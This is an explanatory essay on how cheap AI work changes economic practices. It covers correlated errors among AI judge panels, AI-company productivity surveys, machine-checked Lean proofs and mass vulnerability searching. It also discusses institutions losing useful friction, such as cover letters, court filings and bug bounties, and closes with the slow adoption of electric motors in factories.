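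The firm could also let the model try again after a failure. A second attempt and another check cost $67.20, so this pays if the second attempt has more than a 28% chance of success. That chance is probably lower than the first time, since a task the model has already failed is more likely to be one it cannot do. The calculation also assumes that the engineer notices every failure, and a missed one could cost more than everything in the table.

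### Nine judges, two votes

Checking takes half an hour of an engineer's time in this example, so firms have a strong reason to give it to machines too. A single model makes mistakes, but if several models voted and their mistakes were independent, the majority would rarely be wrong.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies. For each of the 1,000 items in the main set, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how strongly each pair of models' mistakes were correlated across the items.

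If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Five of them would have been equivalent to 1.96. Adding more similar models could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

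The panel's majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached the correct majority about 94% of the time. On two other sets of items, the best model was more accurate than the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so a firm that treats a unanimous vote as proof will miss many mistakes. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

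Some of these items are ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too, but shared difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall. Kohli found a similar number of effective votes when models had to choose the better of two answers.

Using judges from different companies doesn't help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 on a test of this second kind, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak judges worked better. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent votes, and adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.83. But the weaker models make more mistakes, and the panels with the most independent evidence did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

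## Which practices has cheap machine work already changed?

Most studies of AI at work measure how much faster people finish tasks they already had. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group got in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

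An experiment with a fixed task can't show whether people take on work they would once have skipped, so researchers have to ask them, or look for projects so large that no human team would have attempted them. Most of this evidence comes from AI companies, whose staff get the best models early and don't pay for them.

### Work that staff would have skipped

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. They used Claude in about 59% of their work, so these new tasks made up roughly 16% of everything they did. The new tasks included documentation, extra tests, interactive charts and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem.

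The 27% figure is less precise than it looks. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, asked respondents what share of their work with Claude "no one would have done" without it. They chose from five bands, starting with 0–20% and 20–40%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these bands, a respondent who meant zero counted as 10%, and the average of the actual estimates could be anywhere from 17% to 37%.

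Anthropic also asked for respondents' names on the questionnaire, and it acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. Of the 207 people Anthropic approached directly, 31% replied.

Anthropic classified its staff's coding sessions with Claude and found that 8.6% of tasks were small fixes that people usually put off, such as tidying badly organised code. This figure comes from records of the sessions, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But the records show only the type of each task, and staff might eventually have done some of these fixes without Claude.

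People can easily overstate the value of work done with AI, even when the work is new. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR suspects that people were spending time on less valuable tasks that AI had made quick.

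Suppose a researcher used to spend eight hours a day on core work. With AI, that work takes four hours, and the researcher spends the other four building charts that would have taken 16 hours by hand. The day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the researcher reports a threefold speed-up. But if the charts are worth as much as four hours of core work done without AI, the day's output is worth only 1.5 times as much as before.

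Counting the human hours a task would have taken exaggerates its value if the task became worth doing only when its cost fell. Such a task is worth less than it used to cost. People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can also be badly wrong. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a later poll, from March 2026, in which the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced four times as much with the company's newest model as they would have with no AI. The poll does not update the 27%, because it covered only the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway and so left out the new work.

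The same report does give examples of new work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody had thought the fixes worth that much of an engineer's time, so the estimate is better evidence of why the errors had remained than of how valuable it was to remove them.

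Anthropic has also started using an automated reviewer to check every proposed code change before it enters the company's software. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. As with the flagged contracts, the total cost depends on how many false alarms engineers have to examine.

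### Several agents for each researcher

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, measured how much the company's researchers used coding agents. OpenAI valued this use at the prices it charges customers and counted eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. The table also includes a March figure that Tunguz (2026) read from OpenAI's data, and October figures from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a summary of a second OpenAI report.

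| 2026 | Median researcher's daily use at list prices | Agent workdays for each human workday |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | Under 1 |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | 3.1 |
| October | $2,400 | 5.7 |

By October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak. Some used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

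These figures don't show that the work was worth its list price, because the researchers didn't have to pay it. OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the agents. The median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. That suggests they valued the agents highly, but the trade was hypothetical, and staff also complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop".

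The number of experiments OpenAI's researchers ran suggests that they were doing more, not only doing the same work faster. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter reached the highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Cheap labour should have this effect, just as Stigler's buyer asks more sellers for quotes when each quote costs less to get. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, and experiments need computing power as well as someone to set them up, so the record can't show how much the agents contributed.

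The charts in OpenAI's November report add to this doubt. Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off while token use rose sharply. Computing power may have become the bottleneck. Researchers were also giving agents other jobs, such as watching training runs and solving technical problems. Agents took over some work that people had been doing. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

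The agents also got better at finishing tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The mix of tasks changed over that time, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing tasks that suited the agents better.

### Sixty attempts and one check

A machine that usually fails can still be useful if its attempts are cheap and its successes are easy to recognise. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of success. If attempts are independent, the chance that 60 of them all fail is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so at least one succeeds about 95% of the time. A firm is unlikely to pay 60 engineers to attempt the same job separately, but it might pay for 60 machine attempts at $1 each.

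Someone still has to find the attempt that worked. If an engineer charges $60 to check each attempt and stops at the first success, the firm will pay for about 19 checks on average, or more than $1,100. An automatic test that costs a cent per attempt would cut the cost of the whole search to about $61.

The test also has to be reliable. On average, 3 of the 60 attempts are right and 57 are wrong. If the test passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, about three wrong answers will pass. An answer that passes is then about as likely to be wrong as right, so the engineer still has to check it.

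The calculation also assumes that each attempt has its own chance of success. A 5% success rate across many problems can arise in very different ways:

| What lies behind the 5% | Chance that 60 attempts include a success |
|---|---|
| Every problem yields to 5% of attempts | 95% |
| Half the problems yield to 10% of attempts, and half to none | 50% |
| One problem in 20 always yields, and the others never do | 5% |

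In the last case, the other 59 attempts add nothing, because they repeat the same success or the same mistake. Kohli's nine AI judges had a milder form of this problem. A shared mistake also affected the mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined one argument and other work that depended on it.

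Some research problems have a numerical score, which makes repeated attempts much easier to judge. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the problem of using a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed and tested ideas, shared what they found and reached 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

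The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The score reliably measured success on the experimental problem, but it was less reliable for predicting whether the method would work where Anthropic might want to use it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics suits repeated attempts unusually well, because a computer can check that every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean follows from definitions and earlier results. Writing a proof in this much detail takes people a long time, so they have never done it for most long proofs.

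In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, but the Lean project was expected to take years. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely by itself, later finished a Lean proof in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. People were already doing this job for Fermat, so Claude mainly did it faster. But if a Lean proof takes days instead of years, mathematicians can also check less famous theorems that would never have attracted such a project.

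When attempts are cheap, it also becomes rational to try problems that will probably not be solved. In August 2026 Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic reports that the attempt did produce a new result about the zeta function, the function at the centre of the conjecture. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the result, and Claude and a third employee wrote a version that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. Few mathematicians could justify spending months on such a famous problem in the hope of a useful by-product.

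The following month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down even when the flow starts out smooth. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote its results in Lean so a computer could check them.

The solution alone doesn't show how hard the problem would have been without human ideas. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress made with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had built on a research programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began. Searching within a promising approach can take far fewer attempts than finding one, so a forecaster needs to know whether the machines found the approach or searched within it.

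On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started with a simpler setting, then steered Claude towards another where two ideas seemed likely to combine. Alpöge credited Claude with a key suggestion near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it came with a four-page note but no paper.

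Somebody reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it. Yet the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. They used four checks that Buzzard had proposed eight days before the release, as described in 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026):

1. **The statement.** Lean can't tell whether someone has written down the wrong theorem. Alpöge used a statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that experts had examined.
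2. **The code.** Dozens of people ran the whole proof through Lean, which took about 100 gigabytes of memory, and got identical files.
3. **Hidden changes.** Altering a definition or adding an assumption could make a false proof pass. Two separate tools confirmed that the proof was of Mathlib's original statement.
4. **Lean itself.** Lean's own checking program has had faults before, so people also ran the proof through checkers that others had written independently. One took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

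People needed to understand the mathematics only for the first check, which covered a short statement rather than 17 million lines. A longer proof takes more computing time to check but hardly any more human attention, so mathematicians can use many more machine attempts than an engineer could if they had to read every result.

On 25 November a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The original had already been accepted as correct, but a shorter proof gives mathematicians a better chance of understanding why the hypothesis is true.

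Human attention is still the bottleneck for adding proofs to Mathlib. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that none of the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof can currently enter the library. Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because most of what people submit is poor. The library already had about 3,000 open proposals, with more than 600 active in the review queue.

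### Searching old software for flaws

Most old code works, but as with the unread contracts, a few lines may contain a serious flaw. Cheap machine reading makes it worthwhile to search much more of that code.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic reports that within weeks the model had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. If each flaw took a day to confirm, repair and test, 10,000 would take one engineer about 40 years of work.

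The model's abilities may not fully explain that number, because Glasswing also organised a large search of software that owners might not otherwise have checked. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had used them as widely.

An audit is worth most when many people depend on the same software, just as Stigler's buyer gains more from each price quote when buying a thousand units. A single flaw in a popular programming language can expose many websites. But after someone finds the flaw and writes a fix, the people running each website still have to install it. Cheap machine reading does little to speed up installation, and until they install the fix, news of the flaw can help attackers as well as defenders.

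## What happens when everyone adopts the same cheap practice?

In Stigler's model, each buyer gains less from comparing prices once many others do it too. Sellers then have a reason to change how they price and describe their goods. The gain from a practice can therefore disappear even though it still takes almost no effort.

### How sellers answered price comparison

Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied a market that should have fit the early idea of "frictionless commerce" online, in which search engines would show buyers every price and sellers would have to match the lowest. Dozens of small retailers sold computer parts through Pricewatch, a website that listed offers from cheapest to most expensive. Ellison and Ellison recorded the prices of four types of memory module every hour for about a year from May 2000, and obtained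 sales and cost figures from a firm that sold the modules on two websites.

Buyers reacted to small differences in price. For the firm's lowest-quality modules, a 1% price cut raised sales by roughly 17% to 33%, depending on the type. For one type, a website that fell from first to seventh on the list lost 83% of its sales. With buyers this sensitive, a simple pricing model predicts a profit margin of only 3% to 6% of the price, but the firm's margin was about 12%.

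Sellers protected their margins by making prices harder to compare. Some listed a module for $1 and charged $40 for shipping. Pricewatch responded by capping the standard shipping fee for memory at $11, and later ranked offers by the price including shipping. One company then warned that standard shipping might take two weeks. Other sellers hid the advertised price on their own websites, honoured it only by telephone, or charged 20% of the price for returns.

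The most popular tactic was to advertise a deliberately inferior product. The firm sold some of its lowest-quality modules slightly below cost, but earned about 16% on medium-quality modules of the same types and 27% on high-quality ones. Many buyers came to the website after comparing prices for the cheap module, then bought a better one when the firm encouraged them to upgrade. When a site fell from first to seventh place on Pricewatch's list for low-quality modules, its sales of high-quality modules also fell by 51%, although the list did not rank those.

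A retailer could not easily refuse to take part, because an honest offer of a decent module on fair terms would appear below dozens of cheaper ones. Cutting prices further wasn't attractive either, because the lowest prices drew the customers least willing to upgrade. When one of the firm's sites was first on the list for a larger type of module, 63% of the modules it sold were low-quality, compared with 35% when it was tenth.

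Buyers may still have been better off than before Pricewatch existed. Ellison and Ellison had no earlier margins to compare with, and a 12% margin is small. Their evidence comes from one firm in an unusual market. But sellers clearly kept some of the gain that easy comparison should have given to buyers. The Incidental Economist's *Can shopping ever be easy* describes a later theoretical model in which better search technology can lead firms to try harder to confuse buyers.

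Software that reads the small print for a buyer would defeat some of these tactics, but sellers can also trick the software. When Ellison and Ellison searched Yahoo! Shopping for a memory module in 2001, the five results listed as cheapest came from merchants who had got the search engine to read their price as zero.

### Cover letters that anyone can write

When a tailored cover letter takes effort to write, it shows that the applicant thought the job worth that effort. Suppose ten people apply for a job that suits two of them, and the employer has time for two interviews. If only the two suitable applicants spend an hour tailoring a letter, the employer interviews both. When software can tailor a letter in seconds, all ten do it, and the employer has to choose at random. On average, only one in five interviews then goes to a suitable applicant. The employer would reject anyone who went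 back to a generic letter, so all ten keep tailoring theirs.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) measured how far this happened on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs. In April 2023 the platform gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that wrote a tailored letter with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui and colleagues scored more than 5 million letters from before and after the launch by how closely each letter's important words matched the job description.

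Before the writing tool launched, a letter one standard deviation more tailored was about 17% more likely to win the job. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and access to it helped the weakest writers most. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks, in which an employer contacts an applicant privately, weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Even for letters written without the tool, the link with callbacks weakened by 36%, so applicants who still tailored their own letters got less credit for it.

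It is less clear how much the tool helped the people who used it. An early version of the study reported a 51% increase in their callbacks, a figure that still circulates. The November 2026 revision estimates that access to the tool raised callbacks by 5.2% and that using it raised them by about 44%. Cui and colleagues call these results suggestive because they depend on uncertain assumptions about how the two groups of workers would otherwise have fared. Even if the tool reliably helped some users, the gain would not extend to everyone, since applicants for the same job compete with one another.

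Employers began relying more on work history. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. Employers who had hired on the platform before cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while employers who were new to hiring there cut it by just over a quarter. Hiring rates, completed jobs and wages showed no clear change in the first few months.

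Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to estimate what happens if letters stop signalling ability. Before AI, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. In their model, more able workers find it easier to put effort into an application, so they write better letters and employers can judge ability from them. They estimated the model on data from before AI and then removed letters from the model.

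| Outcome | Change when letters carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total benefit | −4% |
| Employers' total benefit | Up by less than 1% |
| Combined benefit | −1% |

Able workers tend to need higher pay, so they do badly when applicants can compete only on price. Employers get less able workers but pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

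The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Galdin and Silbert simulated the complete loss of the signal, but workers on the real platform used the tool for only about 17% of letters, and tailoring remained about half as strongly linked to callbacks as before. A 1.5% fall in the share of jobs filled would be hard to detect in the platform's data, and hiring rates don't measure the ability of the people hired. Work history may be a poor replacement for letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

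### Courts that cannot stop accepting cases

The effort of writing also limits how many people ask an institution for something. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting stories after receiving five times its usual number of submissions, which its editor blamed on AI. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, point out that US federal courts can't stop accepting cases. They also can't add permanent judges, because only Congress can do that.

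Suppose a court can settle 1,000 cases a year and receives 950. If AI makes drafting cheaper and filings rise by 10%, the court receives 1,045, and its backlog grows by 45 cases a year. After five years, a new case waits nearly three months longer, even if the person who filed it never used AI.

The share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding cases brought by prisoners, stayed near 11% for about two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. If the number of other cases did not change, self-represented cases rose by about 63%. Most of the increase was in areas where the main task is to set out the facts clearly, such as civil rights and consumer credit, with hardly any in patent or securities cases. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 2.6 times as many court records in their first 180 days as they did before AI.

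Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on a sample of federal complaints, the documents that begin lawsuits. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. *The New Pro Se* (2026) looked for signs of AI such as unusually even sentence lengths. Compared with the period before AI, flagged complaints showed a net increase of 13.9% among those written without a standard form, but only 4.3% among those on forms, which leave less room for writing style to show.

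Stanford researchers found that AI use has increased in state courts. *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (KQED, 2026) reports that more than a third of civil lawsuits filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI. In Santa Clara, the share among self-represented people rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (Focal News, 2026).

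These percentages depend heavily on the detector. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, an account by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their method on filings in which judges had found invented citations, and compared those with filings from before ChatGPT.

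Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not show that AI caused a lawsuit, because someone who would have sued anyway may now use AI to write the complaint. Shah and Levy don't claim that AI caused the increase in federal cases, because everyone gained access to the same models at once, leaving no comparison group. Civil cases in state courts also rose, from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, but a researcher at the National Center for State Courts said in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* that administrators did not know for certain whether AI was responsible. Contract disputes drove that increase. They include debt-collection suits, which creditors' lawyers could already file in bulk without AI.

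### Overload or access?

More filings can mean that courts are wasting time on bad cases, or that people with valid claims who could never afford a lawyer can now bring them. Both kinds of case add to the backlog, so the number of filings can't show which effect matters more. It would help to know how often the additional cases succeed.

Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end, which suggests that the new cases are about as strong as the old ones. But self-represented people have always done worse than people with lawyers. Dan Ho, a co-author of the Stanford study, told Focal News that AI could improve complaints by people who would otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at the same institute who did not work on the study, said that AI might help people draft documents without helping them win.

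The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards complaints about banks and credit agencies to the companies, received about 1.3 million in 2022 and 3.2 million in 2024. Most concern credit reports, and credit agencies attribute much of the increase to firms that file disputes in bulk. Shin and Kim ran an AI detector on more than 820,000 complaints to the bureau. Complaints that showed signs of AI use were more likely to win some relief from the company, although the people who used AI may have differed in other ways.

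British councils must consider relevant objections before they approve new buildings. In November 2025 the *Guardian* reported on Objector, a £45 service that uses AI to find grounds for an objection and write the letter. Its founders wanted to help residents who could not afford professional advice. Council staff must still read each letter and decide whether its arguments are relevant, and any delay harms developers and future residents.

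The evidence of overload is clearest where an institution can check whether submissions were any good. In 2019, the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, began paying for reports of security flaws. They eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Before 2025, more than 15% of reports described a real flaw. In 2025 fewer than 5% did, as people sent in plausible but worthless AI-generated reports, and the maintainers had to read more than 20 reports for each real flaw. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the payments in January 2026.

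AI can also produce useful reports about curl. In 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a list of possible problems found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. The people who sent worthless reports had left the checking to curl's volunteers. Such a report takes the sender almost no effort, so even a 1% chance of a reward makes it worth sending.

### When friction does a job

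Zvi Mowshowitz's *Levels of Friction* ranks activities by how hard they are to do. Level 0 activities happen by default, level 1 activities are legal and easy, and level 2 activities are allowed but annoying. Levels 3 to 5 cover increasingly serious prohibitions, and level 6 activities are physically impossible. AI moves many activities from level 2 to level 1 or 0. Mowshowitz gives lawsuits and job applications as examples, and expects cheaper legal defence to only partly offset cheaper lawsuits.

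Mowshowitz thinks friction, such as paperwork, is usually bad. But some friction is "load bearing", because a system depends on it to discourage harmful acts, carry a signal or ration something scarce. For example, a shop can offer generous refunds partly because asking for one is tedious enough that most requests are genuine. If software can effortlessly request refunds for everyone, the shop may have to make its policy less generous, and honest customers would then lose a benefit they seldom used.

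If an institution has to add friction back, Mowshowitz prefers a payment to a tedious procedure, because someone else receives the money, whereas time spent on a form is lost. This is a good argument about waste, but it leaves out who gets deterred. A $100 fee may deter a poor person with a strong claim but not a rich person with a weak one. Tedious procedures are also unfair, because they favour people with free time.

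*AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, lists 50 kinds of interaction that AI has made easier, including patent applications, insurance claims, grant proposals and messages on dating apps. Narayanan grades the evidence for each and warns about figures from companies with something to sell. For example, one security firm cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. By April 2025, AI generated 51% of spam emails.

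The catalogue is a good guide to where trouble might appear, but it can't show how often it does. Narayanan looked for cases in which cheap writing threatens to overwhelm someone, so institutions that coped easily are less likely to be included. Some of the evidence is also out of date. For example, the cover-letter study receives the catalogue's top grade, but the 51% rise in callbacks quoted there is a figure the researchers have since replaced.

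### What each response costs honest users

Institutions have several ways to replace the friction they have lost. Each one burdens some of the people it is meant to protect.

| Response | How it helps | Honest users who lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Make each request cost something again | People with little money |
| Identity checks | Stop one person posing as many | People who need anonymity or lack documents |
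| Quotas | Make people choose which requests matter | People who need many attempts |
| Machine screening | Makes reading cheap too | People whose work the software misjudges |
| New signals | Show quality in a way that is harder to fake | Newcomers |

A refundable deposit can deter careless requests while costing careful users little. Suppose a software project pays $1,000 for a real flaw and asks for a $20 deposit, which it returns if the report is right. Someone whose reports are right 1% of the time expects to win $10 and lose $19.80 per report, so sending them loses money. A skilled researcher who is right half the time loses $10 in deposits on average and still gains $490. If the project stops paying rewards, as curl did, the skilled researcher loses the $500 that each report would have earned on average. But a deposit requires someone to judge each report fairly, and a student without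 a bank card can't pay one.

A fixed fee becomes a weaker barrier as other costs fall. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405. If a lawyer would have charged $2,000 to draft the complaint and AI does it for almost nothing, the cost of starting a case drops by 83%. Raising the fee to $2,405 would restore the old barrier, but it would also keep out everyone the old barrier unfairly excluded.

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, charges representatives who file in bulk but not people who complain on their own behalf. Since April 2025, claims companies and other paid representatives have had to pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, or £75 if the customer wins. Exempting individuals protects their access to the service, but the fee therefore doesn't limit complaints from individuals who use AI.

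Courts can also penalise misconduct after it happens. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that courts worldwide have penalised people for AI-generated errors in more than 1,200 cases. A lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700. Honest users who check their work pay nothing, but the number of cases was still rising, so the penalties had not yet deterred enough people. They may also frighten self-represented people who cannot tell a real citation from an invented one.

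**Identity checks.** In 2021 the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million public comments on a US internet regulation were fake. Most used either real people's names without consent or names that software had made up. Identity checks would have stopped many of the fakes, but they can't stop a million real people from each sending an AI-written letter. The checks also expose people who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting an employer.

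Freelancer.com allowed free members six applications a month, compared with 50 for $4.99 and 100 for $8.95. Cui and colleagues suggest that these quotas may explain why the AI tool did not cause a surge in applications. A worker with six applications has to choose jobs carefully, so an employer can learn something from the choice. But six applications are too few for a new worker who loses most competitions.

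A quota does little harm if honest users rarely reach it. In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Few researchers had been submitting more than six.

People who read submissions may be able to keep up if they can also use AI, but the software makes mistakes. *Who Checks the Citations* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 legal excerpts with errors planted in them. The best model, GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score, which also takes false alarms into account, was only 55%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Liu and colleagues also point out that the software works less well without commercial legal databases, which puts people who can't afford them at a disadvantage.

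Screening for signs of AI can be worse, because it penalizes a style of writing rather than a mistake. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged non-native English speakers, so an immigrant who wrote every word may have to prove it. People who do use AI can easily hide it by paraphrasing the text, which cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6% in another study.

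Courts are also starting to use AI in their own work. Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that people won't know whether the tool is being used on their case. One Los Angeles judge called using AI on claims of racial bias "outrageous" and feared it would erode public confidence. Software can instead help people avoid mistakes. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes plans with the Los Angeles court to test tools that flag errors in eviction cases and refer tenants without lawyers to legal help. If the tools work, honest users will benefit from the screening and the court will handle fewer faulty documents.

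**New signals.** Employers who no longer trust letters can ask for a live interview, a recommendation or a record of past work. Mowshowitz thinks that applying for software jobs through a public website has already become useless, so applicants need some other way in, which is easier to find if they have well-connected friends. On Freelancer.com, workers earn a reputation by completing jobs, so newcomers find it harder to get their first job when employers rely on reputation. They can offer to work for less, but then they give up wages to get a chance that an hour spent on a good letter might once have given them.

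## Why do people often wait to adopt a practice that already pays?

A practice can remain uncommon long after its total cost has fallen below the threshold. Electric motors in American factories are a well-known example. Manufacturers first used them in about 1883, but motors did not drive most factory machinery until shortly before 1920. Some of this delay made sense. A practice that pays for one firm may not pay for another, and a firm that would gain by starting today may gain more by waiting.

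### From one shaft to many motors

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the long shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electricity replaced this system in three stages. Owners first swapped the steam engine for a large motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s, some began using group drive, which gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. In the last stage, unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. The table uses horsepower figures from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

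| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity driving machines |
|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |
| 1939 | 86% |

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so total costs fell by less than 1%. Unit drive offered much larger gains, because owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Firms that had chosen electric drive may have exaggerated its benefits, but a forecaster who counted only the saving in coal would have missed most of the gain.

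In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David attributed much of the delay to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in *Faster, Please!*). Suppose an owner has already paid for a steam factory that costs $80 to run for each unit it makes. A new electric factory would cost $60 per unit to run and $30 per unit to build. The owner keeps the steam factory because $80 is less than $90. A newcomer would have to spend $30 per unit to build either kind of factory, so they choose electricity at $90 over steam at $110. Electric factories can therefore pay for newcomers long before they pay for existing owners, and they spread only as fast as old factories wear out or the industry grows.

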